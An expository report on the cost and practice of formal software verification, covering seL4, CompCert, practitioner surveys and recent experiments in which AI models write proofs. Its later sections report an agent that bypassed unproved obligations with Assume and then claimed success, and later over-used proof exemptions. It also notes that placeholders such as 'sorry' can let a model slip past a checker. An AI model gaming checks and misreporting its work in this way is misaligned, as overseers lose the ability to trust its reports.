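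Heiser calls this vastly over-simplified. Modules are rarely equal, someone has to prove that they work together, and each needs extra specification to describe what the others can expect of it. The extra specification adds to the length that is squared. If it makes each module's specification 50% longer, the five modules cost 1.5² × V/5 = 0.45V, so more than half of the saving remains. If it doubles each specification, they cost 0.8V, not counting the proof that they work together.

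The approach worked well for CompCert, whose 2009 version translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. Joining these proofs takes almost no effort, because two passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run in sequence. For some difficult passes, Leroy's team left the translation program unverified and instead verified a smaller program that checks the result of every run.

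Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 in this way. He describes a microkernel as what remains when you remove the easy parts of a kernel. Almost everything in it is connected to everything else, which is why so much effort went into invariants that cover the whole kernel. In his experience, systems that claim to be similar but more modular have given up generality, speed or both.

The 2016 blog post reports an experiment with software that is easier to divide into parts. The group wrote a file system, BilbyFS, in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the source. The manual proof took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the group verified only two of the file system's operations, which total 500 lines of Cogent. The larger one needed 5,700 lines of proof for 300 lines of code, a ratio of 19 to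 1, the same as for seL4. The file system also used about twice as much processor time as handwritten C versions.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of the code. When programmers change seL4, a computer re-checks all the proofs and reports which parts no longer work, and someone has to repair them. The cost depends less on how many lines changed than on how many invariants the change affects. Klein gives several examples:

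- Small optimizations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.
- A new system call that combines existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week of proof work.
- A new way of keeping track of which programs are ready to run took 9 person-months to verify, partly because it introduced an invariant for the whole kernel.
- Adding interrupts, address spaces and page tables took several person-months to design and write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
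- A new kind of permission for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. It broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

The fourth change enlarged the kernel's prototype by 37% and altered another 12% of it. Under a strictly quadratic rule, a system 37% larger would need 88% more proof effort in total. The actual increase was about 32%, roughly in line with the growth in code. This single case suggests that extending a proof can take less effort than the rule implies when the existing invariants still hold.

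Verification also saves programmers some work because they no longer need to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which are otherwise one of the most common reasons to change a program. In one case, the invariants showed that a 20-line optimization could be a single line.

The team also gave up features and speed to keep the proof manageable, which the person-years don't include. The original proof covers only a version for a single processor. The programmers had to avoid several features of C, and the kernel mostly ignores interrupts while it is running. By 2014 the longest possible delay before it responded to an interrupt was about half a millisecond, roughly ten times what the team thought achievable. Shortening it would have required extra invariants that were difficult and laborious to prove. The team also had an unverified version of the kernel's most important operation that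 took 188 processor cycles instead of 227.

### What the proof found in seL4

In the first stage, the proof team made about 500 changes to the abstract specification and the detailed design. About half related to bugs, such as missing checks on user input or side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. In the second stage, the team found 144 bugs in the C code, after testing and student projects had already found 16.

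Most of the 144 bugs were simple: typing errors, misread specifications, or places a programmer had forgotten to update. Many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code checked for zero instead. None of the C bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the first stage had already removed those from the design. The comparison with testing is somewhat unfair, since few people had used the kernel by then and longer ordinary use would have exposed more bugs.

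Later security proofs took much less effort because the team could work with the short abstract specification and carry the results over to the code. Proving that no program can change data without permission took 7.4 person-months. Klein estimates that proving this directly on the C code would have taken ten times as long. Together, the security proofs added $78 per line to the cost. They led to only one significant change in the code, but they uncovered many hidden channels through which information could pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Anyone who wants complete separation has to configure the system to close these channels.

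seL4 was also tested against professional attackers in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers used it to separate the critical software of an unmanned helicopter from a copy of Linux on the same computer. The attackers had already broken into the original versions of the programme's vehicles, and this time they started with full control of Linux. Klein and colleagues report that the attackers could not get out of Linux or affect the rest of the system, but add that a failed attack does not prove security.

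### Where bugs remained in verified software

Researchers have also looked for bugs in verified software after its release. The best-known comparison is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). They wrote a program that generates random but valid C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared their outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program.

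The researchers found wrong-code bugs in CompCert only in the part that reads the source text, which Leroy's team had not verified. CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because the formal description of the processor left out that limit. The assembler rejected these instructions. After Leroy's team fixed the early problems, the researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. The other compilers all had bugs in their middle stages, which optimize the program. CompCert performs fewer optimizations than the major compilers and so has fewer opportunities for mistakes, but that alone can hardly explain why the researchers found no such bugs in it.

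Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet and two similar projects, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols, where distributed systems often have their most difficult bugs. A project can therefore direct its testing at the unverified code, the specification and the tools.

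A specification can also be correct but leave something out. In 2005, researchers proved that the procedure a device and a Wi-Fi access point use to agree on an encryption key keeps that key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still weaken the encryption by making devices reuse a key. The earlier proof remained valid because the key did stay secret. But the 2005 researchers had not specified when a device should start using the key, so their proof did not cover the flaw.

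### When a proof pays for itself

A proof saves money when writing it and keeping it up to date cost less than the bugs it prevents, counting only bugs that cheaper checks would have missed.

At about $140,000 per person-year, seL4's 11 person-years of proof cost about $1.5 million. The two stages exposed around 390 bugs, at a cost of about $4,000 per bug, or just over $7,000 with the tools included. If further testing would have found nine in ten of these bugs anyway, only about 39 were found because of the proof, and each would have to cause an average of $40,000 in damage for the proof to break even. A single kernel failure in a medical implant or an aircraft could easily cause more damage than that.

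The number of users matters just as much. A proof costs the same whether ten people run the program or a hundred million, while the damage from a bug grows with every copy. A proof is therefore easier to justify for compilers, kernels and encryption libraries. The seL4 team designed a general-purpose kernel so that many products could share one proof. But the company that pays for a proof often doesn't suffer the losses from bugs. If customers bear most of them, a proof may be worthwhile for society but a bad investment for the vendor.

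Engineers can also choose how much to verify. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two classified networks at a time and must never let information pass between them. It runs several copies of Linux, each with around a million lines of code. At seL4's price of $362 per line, verifying one copy would cost $362 million, or far more under a quadratic rule. Klein considered functional proofs on that scale infeasible. The design instead relies on seL4 to isolate each copy of Linux. The only other program that has to be trusted is about 2,000 lines long and would cost about $720,000 to verify at the same price.

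Cheaper proofs would make verification worthwhile for more programs, which is one reason for the current interest in having AI systems write them. Frequent changes make verification harder to justify. If a program changes every week and its bugs take an afternoon to fix, its developers would keep paying to repair the proof and get little in return.

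## Who can do the work: surveys and studies of users

Researchers who specialize in verification put in most of the person-years behind seL4, CompCert and IronFleet. Whether other engineers could do the same work depends on which skills it requires, and expertise in formal verification covers at least four.

### Four different skills

*QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that needs all four. The task is to verify a program that decides whether a string of characters matches a pattern. The pattern a\*b, for instance, stands for any number of a's followed by one b, so "aaab" matches it.

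Someone first needs to know the application well enough to say what these patterns mean to the people who use them. Someone then has to write that meaning down as a specification, a set of rules that don't mention the program, such as "if a string matches r, it also matches the pattern 'r or q'". The program calls itself on smaller pieces of the problem, so proving that it stops also requires a measure that shrinks with every call. Finding that measure takes the same kind of insight as finding an invariant. Finally, someone has to know the proof tool's commands and libraries well enough to get it to accept the argument.

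The three families of methods need these skills in different amounts:

| Skill | Model checking | Automated solvers | Interactive proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the application | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Writing the specification | Needed, often in temporal logic | Needed, as annotations in the code | Needed |
| Finding invariants | Rarely needed | Often needed | Needed |
| Steering the tool | Mostly choosing how much detail to model | Needed when the solver is slow or gives up | Needed at almost every step |

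### What practitioners and experts report

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who use interactive proof or solver-based tools. They approached 56, mainly through professional contacts and referrals. Of the 30, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, 13 were senior researchers, and three called themselves software developers or proof engineers. Nine worked in industry, but 27 of the interviews covered projects in companies or with industrial partners. The researchers left one interview out of the analysis because the person had no relevant experience.

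Of the remaining 29 people, 19 said that verification takes a lot of expertise and that this holds back adoption. Twelve mentioned the steep learning curve, and nine said that verification requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. These counts come from open conversations, so the other ten people may just not have brought up expertise.

Brugger and colleagues draw out four things that help a project succeed: concentrating on the most critical components, starting early, having mature tools, and fitting verification into the way engineers already work. They also identify five barriers:

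- The benefits often don't justify the cost. One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive", and 22 of the 29 named how critical the software is as a key test of whether to verify it.
- Writing specifications and annotations adds a lot of work. In some projects this was the bottleneck, rather than the proof.
- The work needs specialized knowledge and a distinct mindset.
- Automation saves effort but leaves users with too little control.
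- Proofs are hard to maintain when the code changes.

The barrier about automation shows why solvers don't remove the need for skill. A solver given too many facts can get stuck on irrelevant ones. One interviewee said that an overloaded solver cannot even prove that one plus one equals two. Users then have to work out which facts matter and hide the rest, or split the proof into smaller pieces. When the solver returns "unknown", they have to guess whether the code is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the solver needs more help.

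The advice to start early also conflicts with the last barrier, since code changes most at the beginning. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest balancing early verification against a stable design. Eleven interviewees said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of little use without them. These interviewees mostly verify ordinary, hand-written software, and their answers support the "well-specified" half of Khlaaf and Ryan's claim.

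A larger survey asked about formal methods in general, including model checking and lightweight checks inside ordinary programming tools. For Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, the organizers drew up a list of 230 prominent people in the field, cut it to 170, and received 130 replies. One question offered a list of possible obstacles to industrial use and let each expert choose up to 12:

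| Obstacle | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods are poorly integrated into industrial design | 66.9% |
| The learning curve is steep | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| The methods cost too much, with no immediate added value | 26.9% |
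| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

Cost ranks much lower here than in the interviews. Part of the difference probably comes from the broader definition, because a lightweight check that runs automatically costs far less than a proof of functional correctness. On a separate question, 58.5% of the experts thought formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, and another 15.4% thought they pay off immediately.

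Both groups consist of people who chose the field and stayed in it. Garavel and colleagues selected experts for their standing, and 17 of the 30 people whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed help develop the tools they use. Neither study includes engineers who tried verification and gave up, or companies that decided against it, so the favourable answers should be discounted somewhat. The complaints are more convincing, since the people making them have reasons to speak well of the field. The complaint that "engineers lack proper training" is different because it is about other people's education rather than the methods. It may be true, but an opinion survey can't show that better-trained engineers would use formal methods more. Experts may also have forgotten what they found difficult as beginners, so studies that set people tasks or watch them work are better evidence of those difficulties.

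### Mistakes in writing specifications

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, which many model checkers use. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk, and nobody in a fairly knowledgeable audience noticed.

In the first round, 90 students wrote and answered questions, and three later rounds used the most revealing ones. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The 29 researchers among them worked mostly in formal methods, and all had seen the logic before.

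| Group | People | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |

One formula that misled people in all three groups describes a panel with a red light:

R ⇒ X(X(X(R)))

R means that the light is on, ⇒ means "if … then", and X means "in the next step". Several people read the formula as "whenever the light is on, it is on again three steps later". But a formula in this logic applies to the first moment of a run unless it contains an operator that extends it. This one says only that if the light is on at the start, it is on three steps after the start. Suppose the light is off in step 1, on in step 2 and off from then on. The formula is true of this run, because the "if" part is false in step 1. The misreading is false of it, since the light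 is on in step 2 and off in step 5. To express what those people had in mind, the formula needs the operator G, "always", in front:

G(R ⇒ X(X(X(R))))

Leaving out "always" was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. It can make a check worthless. For example, an engineer might leave it out when writing a formula to verify that whenever a process asks for the printer, it eventually gets it. If no process asks at the first moment, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards, so the model checker will correctly accept even a system that never prints anything.

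The error rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. In the 2021 class, 18 answers counted as wrong were correct for another reasonable reading of the English sentence. Students also had instructions to check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas an engineer with a working tool could test them on examples. The researchers wrote only two formulas each, 58 in all, so their 28% error rate is a rough figure. Even so, people who already knew the logic got more than a quarter of short formulas wrong, and no proof tool can compensate for such errors.

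### What beginners find hard in an interactive prover

At Delft University of Technology, final-year computer science students spend about 20 hours learning Agda, an interactive prover that is also a programming language. For *Pinpointing the Learning Obstacles of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, Juhošová, Zaidman and Cockx asked the students to list the obstacles they had met and rate each from 1 (minor inconvenience) to 10 (blocking). Of the 224 students on the course, 41 took part, and 35 of them listed 99 valid obstacles in total.

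Only 21 of the 99 concerned unfamiliar concepts or difficult theory. Another 72 concerned the design of the language and the quality of its tools, including installation, documentation and error messages. Students gave unclear error messages an average rating of 7.1 and complex theory 4.6. In an example from Juhošová and colleagues, a programmer writes "(a, b)" where Agda requires a space before the comma. Agda reports that it could not parse the expression, adds irrelevant details about operators, and removes the colour highlighting from the whole file.

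These are students' own accounts, from a course that took them only as far as short exercises, and verifying a kernel would surely involve harder problems. But an experiment suggests that some of the early difficulty is avoidable. The thesis *Enhancing Proof Assistant Error Messages with Hints* added hints to Agda's error messages for three common mistakes: missing spaces, characters that look alike, and too few inputs to a function. In a comparison involving 70 students, the hints led to a statistically significant increase in submissions that Agda accepted. Khakimova, Juhošová and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Interactive Theorem Prover Error Messages with Hints*, conclude that such hints are a viable step towards making provers more widely accessible.

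Beginners can also do much more than exercises. Bayer, David and colleagues (2021), in *Beginners' Quest to Formalize Mathematics*, describe how an undergraduate group in Bremen used Isabelle to check the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has whole-number solutions. They argue that their example shows proof assistants to be feasible for beginners. Students who take on such a project are not typical, though. They also started with a precisely stated theorem and a published proof, whereas people verifying software usually have to work out for themselves what to prove and why it is true.

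### How experienced users work

For *QED in Context* (2025), Shi, Torczon and colleagues watched 15 Rocq users and 15 Lean users do their own work for about an hour each. The Rocq users had a median of four years' experience and the Lean users two. Most of the Rocq users worked on programs or programming languages, while all the Lean users worked on mathematics.

Fourteen of the 30 people realized partway through a proof that they should change the statement they were proving. Two of them reached a step where only "false" was left to prove, and traced this to errors in their statements. Another noticed that two expressions had incompatible types and spent the next half hour rewriting the statement, occasionally returning to the proof to see whether the new version worked better. Fifteen people found that they needed a lemma they had not planned for.

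The number of changed specifications is more striking because the observers had encouraged participants to choose work that centred on proofs. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using the solver-based tools F\* and Verus, reports a similar pattern. It also cites an earlier month-long study of Coq users, in which more than 75% of proof attempts required changes to the initial definitions or specifications.

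Proof writers often discover that a statement is wrong only when they get stuck trying to prove it. They then need to know which correction still captures what the system's users want, so they must either understand the application themselves or be able to ask someone who does. This makes it difficult to divide the work neatly between a person who knows the application and writes the specification, and a proof specialist who does the rest.

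Expertise also depends on particular tools. *What's in a Proof?* reports that even experts found it hard to work in the study's environment without their usual set-up. A company that hires a specialist in one prover therefore can't assume the person will be as productive in another.

### Why some engineers need only weeks

In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that engineers had learned TLA+ from scratch and obtained useful results in two to three weeks. This is the time it took them to start being useful, so it isn't comparable to the years recorded for seL4, an interactive proof project. Those years are the total labour that went into a finished proof, much of it by people who were already skilled.

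The tasks also differ. The Amazon engineers described the designs of their own systems and had a model checker look for violations. Because they already knew the application and did not have to find invariants or guide a proof, they mainly had to learn how to write a precise description. They also checked designs, often in small configurations, whereas the seL4 team had to connect every line of the C code they verified to a specification.

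Useful results are also easier to get when the aim is to find bugs. If the model checker produces a run in which two customers' data get mixed up, the engineer can follow it step by step and see whether the problem is real. A beginner can therefore trust a bug report even after making mistakes elsewhere in the model. The engineer can't check a "yes" this way, as the printer example shows. Three weeks may well be enough for a beginner to find serious design errors, but not necessarily to produce successful checks that can be relied on without review by someone more experienced.

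### The supply of specialists

There is little evidence on how many specialists there are, and it is mostly indirect. Brugger and colleagues describe the community of practitioners as relatively small and expertise as scarce, and they advise companies new to verification to work with the tools' developers. Garavel and colleagues mention the rise of "verification engineer" as a job title, but warn that many universities are cutting back courses in formal methods, probably because people consider them too difficult. They add that companies have moved many engineers with this training to other priorities, especially artificial intelligence. These remarks come from the introduction to their report, not from survey results.

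Few people may be trained in formal methods partly because there is little demand for them. One expert in the 2020 survey suggested judging the influence of formal methods by job offers, sales of software licences and research contracts, and did not see a big impact by any of these measures. Students have little reason to spend years learning a skill that few employers ask for, and employers are reluctant to depend on it because so few applicants have it.

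DARPA, which ran the helicopter exercise with seL4, is trying to reduce this dependence through a programme called PROVERS, which aims to let engineers who are not proof specialists use formal verification tools. The studies of beginners suggest that better tools could remove some early obstacles. A harder test would be whether an ordinary product team can change verified code, repair the broken proofs, and notice when the specification needs to change, without a specialist's help.

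## Experiments in which AI systems write the proofs

A product team might not need a proof specialist if software could write and repair the proofs. Researchers have tried using language models to do this for real code, including seL4.

### How a model and a proof checker work together

Most of the experiments use the same loop. A model receives a statement and proposes a full proof or just the next step. A proof tool accepts the proposal or returns an error message, and the model uses the message to try again. The loop ends when the tool accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out.

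*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a theorem from seL4 about capabilities, which are tokens that entitle a program to use part of the machine. The theorem states that if the kernel contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), swapping two valid capabilities creates none. Human experts proved this in three short steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, both failed. One attempt relied on a lemma that doesn't exist, and Isabelle rejected it with the message "Undefined fact". Several more rounds with error messages as feedback didn't produce a valid proof either. These failures wasted some computing time, but Isabelle never accepted a false proof.

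The checker cannot detect a wrong specification, because it compares the proof only with the statement, and neither records what the statement's author meant. Suppose someone forgets the last condition in the sorting specification, that each number must occur as often in the output as in the input. A model could then write a sorting function that loses duplicates, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification, and the checker would be right to accept the proof.

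A model can also get past the checker without proving anything, because most proof tools let users postpone a step. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in the programming language SPARK, an instruction called Assume makes the tool accept a fact without proof. People need these placeholders while they work, but experimenters have to look for them before counting a model's proof as complete.

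### Kleppmann's prediction

In *Prediction*, published on 8 December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His first reason is that AI would make proofs cheaper. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4, and he argues that for most programs the bugs cost less than a proof would. Models were already writing proof scripts with expert guidance, and he expected them to need no guidance within a few years. His second reason is that models produce a great deal of code, and he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He also thinks proof scripts suit language models unusually well, because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense" when a checker rejects every invalid proof.

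That last argument is strongest for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, because solver-based tools usually have a larger trusted base.

Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to become writing the specification. He still counts this as progress, because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof. He suggests that models could also translate between English and formal logic, and he thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. The evidence is considerably better for his view of proofs than for his view of specifications.

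### How much of seL4 the models proved

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. They trained it on about 200,000 proof steps from seL4, each with an explanation of what the step achieves. For a new theorem, the model receives the relevant definitions and lemmas and writes the whole proof without using Isabelle along the way. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the parts of the project that the seL4 developers list as important. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems.

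He and colleagues proved up to 77.6% of their theorems with a model of similar size, mainly by searching. At each point in a proof, the model generates 128 possible next steps and Isabelle tries them. If a step names a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard steps that lead to something false. For one basic theorem about machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to a situation the search had already reached, and just over half of the rest led to something unprovable. When the search fails, Sledgehammer, the part of Isabelle that calls automated solvers, tries to complete the most promising attempts. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems.

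The two results don't show which system is better, because the systems were tested on different theorems. He and colleagues also drew many of their test theorems at random from the whole project, so the training data contained many closely related ones. The success rate was 89.0% on the random test set, but 69.8% on theorems from three parts of the project that the researchers had excluded from training.

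The system also looks better when measured by theorems proved than by lines of proof, because short proofs are easier to find. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. It proved about a fifth of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

The researchers also report that the system saves experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort. They calculated this by giving it the beginning of each human proof and seeing how much it needed before it could finish. But the calculation weights a one-line proof the same as a hundred-line proof, and 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points come from theorems that the system proved without help. Help made little difference to the rest, and the system failed to complete 14% of the theorems even with the first 90% of each human proof.

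In both experiments, the models started from finished statements. People had already written the definitions, chosen the invariants and split the work into lemmas, which were some of the most laborious tasks in the original project.

### What a machine-written proof costs

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-writing agent designed to reduce the fees paid for using companies' models. Most such agents edit a text file. Every edit moves the lines below it, so the agent has to keep checking where the errors are and what remains to be proved, and each check resends the entire conversation so far. The new agent instead edits a tree that stores each step with the goals it leaves open. On problems that both could solve, an agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much, after adjustment for discounts on repeated input.

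The researchers tested their agent on competition mathematics and on proof obligations from verified programs. These are the average fees per solved problem:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Program verification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.4 | $10.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.4 | $3.9 |

The agent solved over 99% of the mathematics problems and around 90% of the program-verification problems.

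Xu and colleagues also estimate the cost of proving all of seL4 this way. They count about 70,000 proof goals, or 140,000 including those that later changes replaced. At $12.6 per goal, the total would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million.

The $12.6 figure was a different agent's average cost on mathematics benchmarks. In the table above, program verification costs about eight to ten times as much as mathematics. If the other agent's cost rose by the same factor, the total would be roughly $7 million to $17 million. At the new agent's prices for program verification, the total would be between $0.3 million and $1.5 million.

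These figures are uncertain, and the true price could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than ten million. The figures may be too high because many seL4 theorems are easy enough for Sledgehammer, which involves no model fees, whereas the researchers chose their program-verification benchmark partly because solvers do badly on it. But the averages also leave out problems that the agent failed to solve, which people would have to prove. The total also depends on what is counted, since the data set that He and colleagues used contains only 29,125 seL4 theorems.

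Even the original estimate would not be much of a saving, since the first seL4 proof cost about $1.5 million in labour. The 70,000 goals probably include proofs that the team added later, however, so the two figures may not cover the same work.

### Security software written and proved by coding agents

The seL4 experiments used existing code and statements. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how coding agents wrote new security software, its specifications and its proofs. Philipp works for the German security company secunet. The software includes encryption routines, several secure connection protocols and a messaging program. The agents wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada with a solver-based proof tool called GNATprove.

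For each module, an agent started from a description or a published standard. It wrote tests, a specification, the code and the loop invariants, and then ran GNATprove. If a proof obligation failed, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant or a limitation of the solver. It tried simple repairs, such as a more precise data type, before giving the solver more time. After each project, the agent added what it had learned to a file of instructions for the next one.

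Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no difference in quality. The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but never wrote code, specifications or proof steps.

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. Of these obligations, 5,039 belong to a data structure that a person wrote, which leaves 44,241 for the agents. Two facts were too hard for the solvers, so an agent proved them interactively in Isabelle.

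Most of the proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof does. The agents proved functional correctness for some older encryption routines, such as AES, and for the code that reads digital certificates. For the protocols and the newer routines designed to resist quantum computers, they proved only that the code doesn't make errors such as reading outside an array or using a variable before it has a value. A routine without such errors could still encrypt messages incorrectly.

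Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them, the key-exchange routine FrodoKEM, took about six of those hours. A junior developer had needed six weeks, or about 240 hours, for a comparable implementation and proof, so using the agent reduced the human time by a factor of 40. Philipp lowers that factor to 20 when he counts the extra time spent reviewing the work and building the instruction file.

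The claimed saving of 20 to 40 times rests on this one comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative only. It compares a junior developer's working time with a supervisor's, for a proof that covers only run-time errors. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for functional correctness, which requires finding much more complicated invariants. Even a factor of five, though, would be a large saving for a proof of this kind.

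### What the proofs missed

The agent's version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, passed every proof but used the wrong keys. The standard says that each key comes from scrambling four values in a fixed order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

K is the secret the two computers share, H identifies their initial exchange, X is a letter that indicates which key to produce, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The agent swapped H and X:

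HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The opening exchange still worked because it depends on H but not on these keys. The first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. The specification did not define the order of the values, so no proof obligation covered it. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated successfully because both would have made the same mistake.

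In FrodoKEM, the agent always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version of the routine but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs succeeded, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest version. Only the official tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

The agent also tried to avoid difficult proofs. In its first attempt at ML-KEM, another key-exchange routine, it used Assume to accept obligations it couldn't prove, then reported success. A person noticed, and the instructions now forbid this. Later the agent marked many parts of the code as exempt from proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban exemptions outright because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, needs them. People still have to check whether each exemption is justified.

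The agents had written both the specifications and the code, so the same misunderstanding could affect both. The official tests and independent programs caught the mistakes in SSH and FrodoKEM. Such tests and programs exist because encryption standards are public and many people implement them. A company's own billing system usually has no official test data and no second implementation, so similar errors in it would be harder to find.

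### What specialists still had to do

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach describe their own work at Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for clients. They translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and used two AI provers. In February 2026, one of them, Aleph, proved two theorems about a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation. The first is that the function's result never exceeds a given maximum. The second is that the calculation never shrinks the problem past its final size, but it covers only the simpler case in which no further input arrives during the calculation.

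Aleph broke the proofs into small lemmas that could be useful elsewhere. But the two theorems are weak specifications, because a function that always returned zero would satisfy both, even though the calculation would then make no progress.

Klaus and colleagues report that the AI provers handled branching code, simple arithmetic and routine simplification well, but that people still had to find loop invariants, choose suitable mathematical definitions and write the specifications. Their evidence is two finished theorems and some informal experiments. Later in the year, Philipp's agents did write their own invariants, though most of these only had to rule out run-time errors, which is usually easier.

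Specialists have had more success when they supervised closely. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that decides which type labels Isabelle must print so that it can read its own output back correctly. Nobody had stated precisely what the algorithm should guarantee. Claude Opus 4.6 and a human expert independently wrote definitions and pen-and-paper proofs. A second agent then translated both versions into Isabelle and later generalized one after a hint from an expert.

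The researchers obtained three complete Isabelle developments after a few reviews, without writing any Isabelle code. This is better evidence that models can help with specifications, since the definitions didn't exist beforehand. But the reviewers were specialists in this kind of mathematics, and they call Claude "not logically infallible". The proofs cover a simplified version of the algorithm rather than the program that Isabelle uses.

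### Fixing real bugs with proofs

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specifications help an agent fix real bugs. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from public Python projects. The agent reads a description of each issue and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the issue is resolved.

One issue is a report that the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off part of a histogram. The formal specification for this issue requires that the box around the plotted points contain every point and that each of its four sides touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an absurdly large box would be acceptable.

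AI agents with access to the correct fixes and the hidden tests wrote these specifications for all 500 issues. For functions that the fix uses but doesn't change, the agents wrote assumptions and tested them on many inputs instead of proving them. The researchers accepted a specification only if a correct fix satisfied it and the original, faulty code did not. Other language models also searched for mistakes.

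Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues under different conditions:

| What the agent received | Issues resolved according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verification tool and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

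The ranges come from three verification tools. With a correct formal specification, the average was 95.1%, about ten percentage points higher than without one. Knowing where to make the change accounts for about three of those points. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

In a separate test, the agent wrote specifications without fixing the issue. Only 56% passed an audit by three language models. The most common problem, found in 42.5%, was that the specification covered too little of the behaviour the issue called for. A bug fix often involves several functions, and the agent might describe one perfectly and ignore the others.

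This may explain why the agent's own specifications seemed to help slightly when it had the location of the fix, and therefore knew which functions to include. With the location and a specification it wrote itself, between 89.6% and 92.0% of its fixes passed both the hidden tests and verification, compared with 88.2% that passed the tests when it had only the location.

The audit also found faults in 50.5% of the specifications that accompanied successful fixes and 92.3% of those that accompanied failed ones. An engineer would therefore have learned fairly little from seeing that a model had verified its fix against its own specification.

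The agent made the ten-point gain with supplied specifications that contained information from the correct fix and the hidden tests, which nobody has when a real bug report arrives. It also passed more tests with the specification in structured English than with the formal ones. The agent may have benefited mainly from knowing exactly what people wanted, rather than from having it in formal logic.

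A different advantage of the formal version is that a tool can check the result against it. The success rate of the English-guided fixes fell from 97.8% to 80.0% when auditors looked for inputs on which those fixes behaved differently from the official ones. Requiring proofs for the formally guided fixes reduced their success rate by only 0.9 points on average. The comparison isn't exact because the two checks are different.

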